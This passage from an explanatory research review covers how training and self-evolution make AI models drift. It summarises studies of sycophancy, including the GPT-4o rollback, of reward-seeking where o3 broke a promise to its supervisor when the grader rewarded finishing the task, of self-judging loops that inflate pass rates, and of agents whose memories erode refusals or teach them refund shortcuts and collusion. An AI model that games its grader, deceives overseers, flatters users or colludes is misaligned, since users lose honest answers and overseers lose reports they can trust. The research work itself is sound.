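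For each value, they trained one copy of a small Llama model with a rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. The gap between the two groups' rates of inappropriate agreement grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. This is the clearest direct evidence that continued optimisation enlarges a bias in the judge. But the effect was small. Models trained with rubrics that emphasised the values ended at 39.9%, against 37.9% for those trained with a neutral judge. For values picked at random, the differences went both ways.

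### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product came from a change to the rewards. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

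The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

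A modest change in how rewards are weighted can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the primary reward scores corrections 0.2 higher than agreement, and the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores agreement 0.4 higher. With 80% of the weight on the primary reward, corrections score 0.08 higher overall. With 60%, agreement scores 0.04 higher, although neither reward has changed. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of its changes, so its explanation remains what it called an early assessment.

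OpenAI had several checks in place before the launch:

- Its automated evaluations of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.
- Its safety evaluations concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes topics such as suicide and health.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
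- Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

OpenAI trusted the good metrics over the testers' doubts and launched the model. The user trial was a particularly weak safeguard because it relied on the same kind of approval that training had just begun to reward. If users like agreement, a more agreeable model will do well in both training and the trial.

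By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behaviour, and it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The next day it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the results of user trials look good.

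This case shows that a company can approve a misaligned update without any human or AI intending the result. It is not an example of slow drift, because the change was sharp and the public noticed it within days. A change a tenth as large would have given the testers even less evidence of a problem.

OpenAI also reported that a model's memory of its user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later tests suggest that personal information can do this without any further training. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic, so the results show how sensitive the models are to personal information,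 not how often real users encounter the problem.

### From pleasing users to pleasing graders

The covariance theorem applies to any behaviour, including the habit of working out what a grader rewards and producing it. A grader is any process that scores the model's output, such as a reward model or a program that checks code. Researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. If answers produced this way are overrepresented among high-reward answers, training will make the habit more common.

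In one transcript, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. A reward-seeking model is usually much harder to recognise, because graders mostly reward what developers want, so it behaves just like a model that aims to do the task well.

The experiment on o3 described earlier avoids this problem by teaching two copies of a model opposite beliefs about its grader. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), explains why each copy also had to learn that somebody else wanted the opposite. In early trials, the researchers taught models about only one authority at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must want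 it too, and adopted it. Similarly, a model that learned only what its grader wanted might follow the grader because it assumed the user wanted the same thing.

In the honesty test, the model had promised its supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the task required. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. It broke the promise 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. An earlier version from the same training run broke the promise 40% of the time in the first case and 24% in the second.

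The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it read any of the documents. So the model became far more honest after learning that the grader rewarded honesty, but no more dishonest after learning that the grader rewarded finishing. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents also made honesty more prominent in general, which would lower both figures but not explain the large gap between them.

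Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models whose motives they had reason to know. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests for reward, and the gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the ordinary model to 86 in the cheating one. The gap rose much less in a cheating version of another model, Kimi K2.5, which fits Redwood's view that this model had learned the habit less deeply. The o3 results come from unfinished versions without safety training, mostly on coding tasks, so they don't show how the released o3 behaves.

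Reward-seeking may grow because it works on almost every kind of task. Suppose training makes 1,000 updates spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, and each success raises the odds of the strategy behind it by 1%. A trick that works on one kind of task gets 10 updates, so its odds rise by about 10%. Guessing what the grader will reward works on all of them, so its odds rise about 21,000-fold. It could start out 10,000 times rarer than the trick and still end up more common. If there were only 10 kinds of task, the trick would get 100 updates and remain more common.

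Two theoretical projects make this idea more precise. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on several training setups and models. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that carry over between environments, such as reward-seeking. A toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to a similar hypothesis, that enough variety lets reward-seeking outcompete other strategies even if it was very rare at the start. This would be a problem for developers, because adding varied tasks is also a standard way to stop a model from learning the wrong lesson.

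Reward-seeking may also be hard to train away. A developer who penalises lying in one kind of test might teach the model only that the grader in that test punishes it. Sycophancy poses a milder form of the same problem, since a model could learn to disagree with users only in the situations its developers check.

Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3. The project compared published versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and found no increase in reward-seeking. Olmo 3 is a small open model that presumably had much less of this training than o3, so both results may be right.

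Yang and colleagues found that, during the same stage of OLMo 3's training, the share of questions on which the model sided with a user's opinion rose by 11.7 percentage points. This was a larger increase than in any earlier stage, even though a program was supposed to be checking the model's answers for correctness. The researchers do not explain the increase. But if both results hold for the same version of the model, reinforcement learning made it more likely to agree with its users without making it more attentive to its grader.

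## What happens when a model is trained on its own outputs and judgements?

Self-training means training a model on data, tasks or judgements that it or an earlier version produced. Developers can use it to reduce the part people play in training. They can let a model write the text that it or its replacement learns to imitate, or they can let the model mark its own answers and train it to earn better marks.

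A company that wants its model to give better financial advice could train it on its own text or its own judgements. To use the model's text, the company could collect 10,000 of its replies and train the next version to imitate them. To use its judgements, the company could have the model write four replies to each question and score them, then train it to make the higher-scoring kind more likely. Imitation passes on whatever the replies contain, good or bad, whereas scoring pushes the model towards the kind of reply it scores highly, even if it rarely wrote such replies before.

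*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) says developers want to train models this way because expert data is expensive and because a model may learn little from people's feedback once it is about as good as they are. The survey describes a loop in which a model gathers data, selects the best of it, learns from it and evaluates the result, without continuing human supervision. Errors could build up over many rounds of such a loop, depending on whether each round reduces or amplifies them.

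### A shrinking share of human text

Campedelli supports the claim that training on AI-generated text makes models diverge from people with a small mathematical model. At training step *t*, the training data is a mixture,

*D*(*t*) = *α*(*t*) × *H* + (1 − *α*(*t*)) × *S*(*t*),

where *H* is a fixed distribution of human text, *S*(*t*) is text the model wrote, and *α*(*t*) is the human share. Training on this mixture gives a new model, which writes the synthetic text for the next step. Campedelli then tracks the statistical distance between the model's behaviour and typical human behaviour. He concludes that the distance grows as the human share falls, and that the model may settle into stable behaviour that is no longer human-like.

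Much of Campedelli's argument rests on assumption. He assumes that the human share of training data falls, because good human text is running out. He calls the growing distance a "central hypothesis", and his equations do not imply it. He argues that drift is unavoidable unless synthetic text mimics human text perfectly, but an imperfect copy guarantees only that the distance is above zero, not that it keeps growing.

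Suppose people flatter each other in 20% of replies, and after each round of training a model flatters two percentage points more often than its training data does. If half the data still comes from people, the model's rate levels off at 24%, and if a tenth does, it levels off at 40%. With no human text, the rate rises by two points each round until the model flatters in every reply. But if copying adds no error, the rate stays at 20% even with no human text. The outcome depends on how large the copying error is and whether it goes in the same direction each time. The gap in the argument is that Campedelli's model doesn't specify either.

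A model can also move away from human behaviour without becoming misaligned. For example, it might flatter less than people do, which its developers may welcome.

Campedelli extends the model to several AI systems that learn from one another's text, and suggests that they may speed up each other's drift. His equations show how one system's drift could reach all the others, but not that it would accelerate. In the flattery example with half human text, suppose one model adds four points of error and another adds none. Trained separately, they end at 28% and 20%. If each takes its synthetic text equally from both, they end at 26% and 22%. Sharing text spreads the drift between the models but leaves their average error at 24%.

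### Copying a trait seldom strengthens it

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) measured how repeated copying affects a trait. They gave each model one of seven traits: sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, superstitious optimism, a mystical and gushing tone, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, or misalignment in the form of reckless financial advice. In mathematics, an idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated.

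For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained a model on a small set of examples that showed the trait. This "seed" model answered open-ended questions, such as requests for advice about work or health, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on its answers. They trained the next copy on that copy's answers, and so on. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 test questions for the trait and for coherence, both on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification if the trait score was at least 15 points above the seed model's in any cycle from the fourth on.

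Most traits stayed level or faded. With enough training examples, the mystical tone lasted for at least 20 cycles without getting stronger. Superstitious optimism grew in some runs that began with 24 seed examples, but with 26 it had almost disappeared by the sixth cycle.

They also trained models on free-form documents instead of chat answers, which is closer to how AI text enters pre-training. They tested only three traits this way, on models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification: five for the mystical tone, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment. In the clearest examples, a trait grew when each model learned from 30 documents but not from 50.

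Chance may explain part of this. If a model shows a trait in half of its documents, the share in a random sample of 30 will typically be off by about nine percentage points, so a few samples in a row that happen to overrepresent the trait could make it more common. In a sample of 1,000, the typical error is below two points. Developers who train on millions of documents would see much less of this random variation.

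Roe and colleagues tested sycophancy, the trait of most interest here, only with supervised fine-tuning. In a few runs it rose and stayed high through the sixth cycle, and the models praised users for stopping their medication or maxing out their credit cards. When the researchers repeated these runs with fresh random sampling, sycophancy amplified again in 5 of 40 runs from the same seed models and in none of 40 from newly trained ones.

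Across all the rerun traits, amplification occurred in 43 of 170 cases with the same seed models and 1 of 170 with new ones. The second figure understates how common amplification is, because many of the new seed models never picked up the trait properly, which left nothing to amplify.

Amplified models also tended to become incoherent. One superstitious model scored roughly the maximum with replies that were mostly lucky emojis, and hopeless models repeated "I'm sorry" over and over. No developer would release these models, so the loss of coherence limits how far such traits can grow in released models. This limit was weaker for sycophancy, because the amplified models praised repetitively but still wrote fluently.

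### Biases the model already had

Other experiments have found that copying strengthens a bias more readily. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, trained GPT-2, a small, old model, on 1,518 American news articles divided equally between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then trained each new generation on articles written by the previous one. A classifier rated 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning before this training, and 53.7% after training on the balanced human articles. The share reached 67.6% in the sixth generation and then levelled off. The centrist share hardly changed over the synthetic generations, so right-leaning articles mainly replaced left-leaning ones.

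The method may have exaggerated the effect because the models wrote deterministically, which normally means always choosing the most likely next word. A model that only slightly favours one continuation then writes it every time, so the next generation learns from one-sided text.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied stereotypes about gender and work. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then on five rounds of biographies written by the model. After each round, the model had to choose between a person's real profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. For each profession, the researchers compared how often the model was right about men and about women. They then averaged the squared differences into a score, with higher scores meaning a larger gap.

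Depending on the run, each round of training started from either the previous round's model or an earlier one. The model either continued a real biography from its opening or wrote a whole biography after seeing three examples.

| How training proceeded | How the model wrote | Before synthetic text | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued | Completing real openings | 13.18 | 15.84 | 15.90 | 19.38 |
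| Restarted | Completing real openings | 13.18 | 17.51 | 14.15 | 17.92 |
| Continued | From three examples | 13.18 | 16.36 | 15.64 | 13.45 |
| Restarted | From three examples | 13.18 | 16.39 | 18.15 | 18.90 |

The gap widened in the first round in every case, but the results varied after that. It grew most when the model completed real openings and training continued from the last model. When continued training used biographies written from examples, the gap ended almost where it began, and by then the model did no better than guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. This is good evidence that synthetic text can widen a gap, but weaker evidence that the gap keeps widening.

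Proskurina and colleagues stress that bias grew while the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, improved from 16.07 to 10.55. However, they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, and a model can probably predict its own writing more easily than a person's. The model's MMLU score fell from 42% to 32% over the same rounds, so a developer who checked general knowledge would have noticed a problem. They would have noticed it late, though, because after one round the bias gap had already grown and the MMLU score had hardly moved.

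Training on earlier models' outputs can change the political views a model expresses without making them more extreme. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), models learned from political tweets written by earlier models, and the share of neutral tweets rose over the generations.

Roe and colleagues may have seen so little amplification, when Wang and Proskurina saw more, because Roe and colleagues implanted traits that the original model barely had. Every cycle restarted from that original, whose own habits worked against the trait. GPT-2's political lean and Qwen's stereotypes, by contrast, existed before the synthetic training began, so the training data reinforced the model's habits. This would fit *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, by Ren and others, which treats training on model-written text like the passing of a culture from one generation to the next. According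 to Roe and colleagues, the paper proves that such training amplifies biases that a model starts with. None of these experiments compared implanted and existing traits in the same set-up, so the explanation remains a guess. If it is right, training on model-written text mainly strengthens habits from earlier training, which in most models include some tendency to agree with users.

### When each round pushes the same way

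Roe and colleagues got reliable amplification only when they used DPO and continued training the same model from one cycle to the next. In each cycle, they used the latest model's answers as the preferred ones and the original model's answers as the rejected ones, then trained the latest model on these pairs. This was meant to resemble a company that keeps updating a model for users who always like the newest version best.

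The experiments tested four traits on one model, Qwen3-4B. Superstitious optimism and the mystical tone grew strongly, in some runs to an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. Traits also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles back instead of from the original model.

A model trained to imitate its predecessor has nothing left to learn once the two match. DPO can keep changing the model, because each cycle pushes it away from the original's answers and towards the latest model's, and the next cycle starts from the resulting model. If the latest model shows even slightly more of a trait than the original, training tends to increase the trait again.

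When every cycle restarted from the original model, amplification mostly vanished, as it did in the earlier calculation of repeated RLHF rounds. The exception was a more aggressive setting, with a constant learning rate and more data, where the trait rose until the second cycle and then stopped. Carrying the weights over between cycles was not enough on its own. Qwen3-4B showed no significant amplification when it was trained repeatedly on its own documents, without restarts or comparisons. The trait grew reliably only when training repeatedly pushed in one direction and each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights.

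Loss of coherence also did less to limit the trait's growth under DPO. Coherence scores usually stayed fairly high as the trait grew, although the models' sentences became much shorter. Roe and colleagues therefore consider this their most worrying setting, and they suggest limiting how many DPO rounds build directly on one another. However, restarting also discards anything useful the model learned in earlier rounds, unless the developer repeats that training.

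The experiment assumes that users would keep preferring the newest model, which is the hardest thing to know about real users. No person or AI judge compared the answers, and users might well tire of a chatbot that talks about luck in every reply. Still, *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) cites other recent work in which retraining on synthetic data, combined with feedback from deployment, amplified a preference bias.

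### A model that marks its own answers

Self-judgement also shifts a model's behaviour, because training rewards whatever the judge accepts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested how this affects a model's accuracy. A Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each problem in a set of school maths problems, then judged its own answers without an answer key. DPO then trained it to prefer answers it had accepted over answers it had rejected. Zhou calls this process self-play.

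Zhou also ran a hidden check that compared each final answer with the correct one from the dataset, and didn't give the result to the judge or use it in training. If the judge's pass rate rises but accuracy on the hidden check doesn't, the extra passes must be mistakes.

After two rounds of self-play, the share of answers that the judge approved on 1,319 test problems had risen from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct had stayed near 20%. This is a very clear case of decoupling from the human reference, since a developer who watched only the judge would think that the model had almost mastered the subject.

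The wrong answers that passed were shorter on average after training and neatly set out, but they contained arithmetic errors. The model had learned more than a formatting trick. When Zhou repeated the training but rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy rose slightly. So the judge's verdicts caused the problem, rather than DPO.

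When Zhou extended self-play to five rounds, the inflated pass rate rose quickly to about 0.9 and stayed there. With Gemma, a model from Google, as both writer and judge, only three of five training runs inflated the pass rate.

### How large can the gap get?

A judge can only overstate accuracy by accepting wrong answers, so the room for error depends on how many answers are wrong. Let *a* be the true accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *m* the share of right answers that it rejects. The pass rate is *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f*. Subtracting the true accuracy gives

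*gap* = (1 − *a*)*f* − *am* ≤ 1 − *a*.

If 20% of a model's answers are right, a judge that accepts 90% of the wrong answers and rejects 5% of the right ones overstates the model's accuracy by 71 percentage points. No judge could overstate it by more than 80 points, or by more than 10 if 90% of the answers were right.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a terse format with its reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, the model started at about 84% accuracy on a similar set of problems, and the gap after self-play was 8.6 points. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the model was right 89% of the time, and the judge slightly understated its accuracy.

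The bound follows from the fact that no pass rate can exceed 100%. It limits how large the overstatement can be but doesn't predict that there will be any. It is also hard to use where it would matter most, because it requires knowing the model's accuracy. A developer can measure that for school maths, but nobody has an answer key for whether advice to a grieving person was right.

### Why a panel of judges shares the blind spot

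Using other models as judges did not prevent the rise in accepted wrong answers. When Zhou had judges from other families and a larger Qwen model score the same answers, without any further training, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 48% to 57% for Llama, from 76% to 92% for Gemma, and from 57% to 77% for the larger Qwen. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma that passed an answer only if all three agreed still accepted 55% of wrong answers in the mildest of three runs, and 65% on average.

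Adding judges helps most when they make different mistakes. Zhou argues that these judges make similar ones because they all respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers look implausible and each judge accepts 20% of them, while the other half look plausible and each judge accepts 90%. Each judge then accepts 55% of wrong answers overall. In a panel of three, all three judges would accept about 37% of wrong answers, compared with about 17% if their mistakes were unrelated, because they tend to accept the same ones. If training then made every wrong answer look plausible, all three would accept about 73%.

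When the panel's verdict was used as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and a fourth judge not used in training also accepted far more of them. Accuracy did not improve. Zhou proves that no rule for combining such verdicts avoids this problem if an extra vote in favour never counts against an answer and every judge's approval rises with the same sense of plausibility. A judge with a different source of information, such as a program that runs the code, would not meet the second condition.

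This blind spot differs from self-preference bias, which *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines as a judge's tendency to favour its own responses. A judge from another company might remove self-preference, but it could still accept the same plausible mistakes.

Self-preference is nonetheless hard to reduce. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), telling models to be "neutral and unbiased" usually did nothing to reduce it. Those tests covered a single round, but in *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), Xu and others had models criticise and revise their own work ten times, on tasks such as translation. GPT-4 and Gemini rated their translations as improving when an independent measure showed no improvement, so they overrated themselves more with each revision. The models were not trained between revisions, which shows that a model's ratings can drift from an outside standard just because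 it repeatedly revises its work to meet its own approval.

### Making the judge answer first

Qwen3-4B, the judge in Zhou's experiment, solved 93% of these problems when it worked through them itself. Yet in a test on 128 problems, it accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers even when Zhou told it to recompute each answer and reject anything doubtful. Seeing the proposed answer seems to have influenced its own working, which Zhou calls anchoring.

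Zhou then had the judge write down its own answer, with the model's answer still visible, and accept the model's only if the two matched. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. Hiding the model's answer until the judge had written its own gave almost the same result on the full test set.

This works because a judge that answers independently can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so it can't approve wrong answers more often than it makes mistakes, which for this judge was about 7% of the time. The judge that was told to recompute accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, about ten times that limit, so it cannot have been working independently.

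Part of the improvement may come from letting the judge reason at greater length. In the repeat with Gemma, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem first could write 2,048 and had reasoning switched on. This makes it less certain that anchoring explains the whole difference, though it hardly matters for a developer choosing a method.

The method also prevented the problem when Zhou used it as the training reward with the model's answer hidden. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Better judging stopped the false progress, but accuracy stayed about the same.

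Committing to a solution first helps only if the judge can solve the task. Zhou had a small Qwen model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and let a judge choose the best. When the same model judged, committing first raised the overstatement from 59 points to 64, because most of the solutions it committed to were wrong. With a judge nearly five times as large, committing first lowered the overstatement from 38 points to 23.

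The task also needs final answers that can be compared for a match, but two good replies to a request for advice may have hardly a sentence in common. Zhou suggests that judges could commit to a marking scheme before reading a reply, but has not tested this. A judge that tends to agree with users might commit to a scheme that rewards agreement.

### Do these results apply to larger models?

Zhou's largest gaps depend on suppressed reasoning, and no developer would normally train a strong model that way. But developers do train models on problems at the edge of the models' ability, where many answers are wrong even with reasoning switched on. The coding experiment is closer to that situation. The small Qwen model had a generous limit on its reasoning, and about 30% of its programs worked. Choosing the judge's top pick of 16 programs raised the overstatement from 20 points to 59, while the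 share that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Low accuracy makes these gaps possible, whether or not reasoning is switched off.

A larger model could be more or less likely to keep a trained-in trait. It may copy its predecessor more faithfully, so that a trait which faded in a small model would persist. It may also judge better, which could weaken the trait. Roe and colleagues included a 70-billion-weight model in their supervised fine-tuning tests, and its traits also amplified only in isolated runs. They ran continual DPO only on the 4-billion-weight model, with at most 160 new comparisons per cycle in the main tests. Commercial training uses far more data, mixes in human text and rewards many things at once. Some of those rewards would counteract a growing trait, as OpenAI's primary reward had counteracted sycophancy before the GPT-4o update.

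The self-play results concern right and wrong answers in maths and code, not values. A model that gets better at convincing its judge has not necessarily changed what it favours. The results are relevant to value drift because training a model on its own judgements rewards answers the judge approves of, and for tact, honesty or political balance there is no hidden answer key to show when approval no longer tracks quality.

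The most direct test of slow drift towards agreement would combine the two experiments by running many rounds of DPO on a model that starts out slightly sycophantic, with real users or an AI judge choosing the preferred answers. Roe and colleagues suggest that continual preference training might well amplify sycophancy, but they did not include it among the four traits they tested with DPO.

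## Do agents that learn from experience lose their alignment?

A self-evolving agent changes while it works, whereas self-training usually changes a model between releases. The agent attempts a task, then uses the feedback to alter part of itself before the next one. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) studies four parts that can change: the model's weights, a memory of past tasks, a set of tools, and the workflow (the sequence of steps the agent follows). The paper calls it "misevolution" when this process goes wrong in unintended ways.

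An agent's behavior can change a great deal while its weights stay the same. A language model's answer depends on its weights and on the text in its prompt, and many agents copy notes from earlier tasks into the prompt. Suppose a customer service agent has saved the note "customer was angry until I offered a refund, then gave five stars". When the agent serves the next customer, that note works much like an extra line of company policy that nobody at the company wrote. Deleting the note removes its influence, whereas a change to the weights is much harder to undo.

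### Self-training and lost refusals

Shao and colleagues studied changes in the weights using Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents coding tasks and learns by solving them. They ran it for 200 steps on two small Qwen2.5 models and tested the models on harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe responses drifted downwards throughout, although the coding tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety training afterwards raised one model's score only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its score before the run.

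One of those two was a base model, which has had no training as an assistant and so has little alignment to lose. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports a similar decline in models that initially refused 96–99% of harmful requests. Their refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps and had levelled off at about 70–75% by step 500. The paper warns that longer runs would probably do more damage, but the plateau gives little reason to expect that.

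### Harmless memories

Among agents with fixed weights, Shao and colleagues found the largest drop in refusals in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on a standard set of software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it for harmful programs, first without these notes and then with them. With the notes, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and it produced a working harmful program for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%. It neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter.

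Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, looked for the cause by giving seven models memories of only harmless tasks, then testing them on harmful ones. In a web-browsing test, GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful tasks without memory and 51% with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17% to 22%. Because a longer prompt can make a model less careful, the researchers also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The rates fell to 38% and 17%, about the same as without memory, so the content of the memories was responsible for the increase.

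Zhao and colleagues argue that the memories describe how to get things done but never when to stop. Each memory is harmless, but together they push the agent towards acting. Agents became less safe when they retrieved more memories at a time. When the researchers added memories of refusing harmful requests, the agents became safer but also refused more harmless requests.

Some of the apparent loss of safety was a gain in competence. Zhao and colleagues read cases where memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In a simulated household, 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, arose mainly because the memory helped the agent format its commands correctly. Those agents had looked safe before only because their attempts failed.

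A change of workflow can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues used an automatic method to improve a coding agent's workflow, and the best version generated three answers and chose the most promising. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. If each answer had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8% of the time. So the model may have been as likely to refuse on each attempt as before, and the new workflow may have discarded most of the refusals.

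### The refund shortcut

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent over 100 rounds and tested it every ten. It behaved safely until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Some time in the previous ten rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. From this it learned that refunds earn high ratings, and it began to offer them when it shouldn't.

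The rating measured only whether the customer was happy, but the company also cared about its money. Christiano's example of falling burglary reports has the same fault, but here the agent learned the shortcut from a single lucky result. The collapse was observed in one simulated agent, with ten test questions at a time, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

The researchers also wrote 40 cases by hand, each with a history of actions and ratings that favoured a bad shortcut. In one, a medical agent whose history had high ratings for reassurance told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Across seven models, the average rate of unsafe responses was 71.8% with these histories and zero without memory. Telling the agents to treat the memories as references, not rules, lowered the rate to 51.4%. Because people wrote the histories, these cases don't show how likely agents are to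 build misleading memories themselves.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeated this kind of test in February 2026 with 11 models, including several of the most capable available at the time. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses for four of the 11 models, without and with the memories.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
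| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 → 90 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 20 |
| Grok 4 | 40 → 70 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 10 → 60 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model that never gave an unsafe response, so something about how developers train a model can protect it, but greater capability alone does not. The protection is narrow, since the same model became less safe in Zhao and colleagues' browsing test, where the memories contained a long record of carrying out tasks and no shortcut for it to reject.

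### Does skipping a tool count as losing a value?

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Tipping Process* that the rewards an agent receives after deployment can make it abandon its trained behaviour. They used GRPO to train a small Qwen3 model to solve maths problems with a coding tool. They then gave it easy problems, kept a record of its choices and rewards in the prompt, and tested it on hard problems. Over five rounds, its use of the tool on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy from 59.2% to 45.2%.

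The rewards explain why the model learned to skip the tool. The scoring deducted 0.7 points for an answer with the tool and 0.2 for one without it. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool was therefore worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by about 42 percentage points on an easy problem, or 10 percentage points on a hard one. The model learned to skip the tool on easy problems, where this was sensible, and then skipped it on hard ones too.

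Han and colleagues describe the change as a move towards self-interested behaviour, but it looks more like a bad habit, because it probably lowered the model's own reward. If the drop in tool use explains the whole drop in accuracy, then each time the model skipped the tool on a hard problem, its chance of a correct answer fell by about 35 percentage points. That means it gave up about 1.75 points of expected reward to save half a point.

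The researchers had trained this model to use the tool, so the change counts as value drift. It is weak evidence about whether the model would become less honest or more willing to cause harm, but it shows how easily a record in the prompt can outweigh training. Before the easy problems, the GRPO-trained model used the tool 12 percentage points more often than the untrained one, and after five rounds it used the tool about 8 points less often. GPT-4.1-mini's tool use fell less, from 58.6% to 47.1%.

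The same researchers also ran an experiment on collusion, which is closer to a question of values. Eight agents running the same model chose simultaneously whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%. If too few did, each colluder lost 20%. An agent that stayed out kept what it had, so colluding raised an agent's expected capital only if the chance of success was above 50%. After each round, every agent saw what the others had done.

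When collusion required only two or four agents, it spread over three rounds, even among agents trained not to collude. When it required six or eight, it declined, often almost to zero. In one game that required four colluders, the number of GRPO-trained agents colluding rose from five in the first round to seven in the second and all eight in the third.

The outcome of such a game depends largely on the first round. When four colluders were needed, 35.7% of the GRPO-trained agents colluded in the first round. If each of eight agents independently colludes with that probability, at least two will collude 84% of the time, at least four 31%, and at least six 3%. An early success then makes the other agents more likely to join in, while an early failure makes them less likely to. There were only seven versions of the game, so each collusion rate seems to be based on 56 decisions.

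Training held up better in a third experiment, in which agents had to push a number up or down according to their role. Over six rounds of bargaining, a model trained with DPO mostly kept to its role, while the untrained model and GPT-4.1-mini abandoned theirs more and more often.

### Failures caused by self-evolution

An agent that fails a safety test after changing itself might have failed it anyway. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared each self-evolving agent with an identical one that could not update itself. Both acted as personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to 89 files of emails, calendar entries, health records and other data. The self-evolving agent first did a series of ordinary tasks, during which it could change its standing instructions, its memory procedures or its tools. The researchers then switched off its updates and gave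 both agents the same safety tests.

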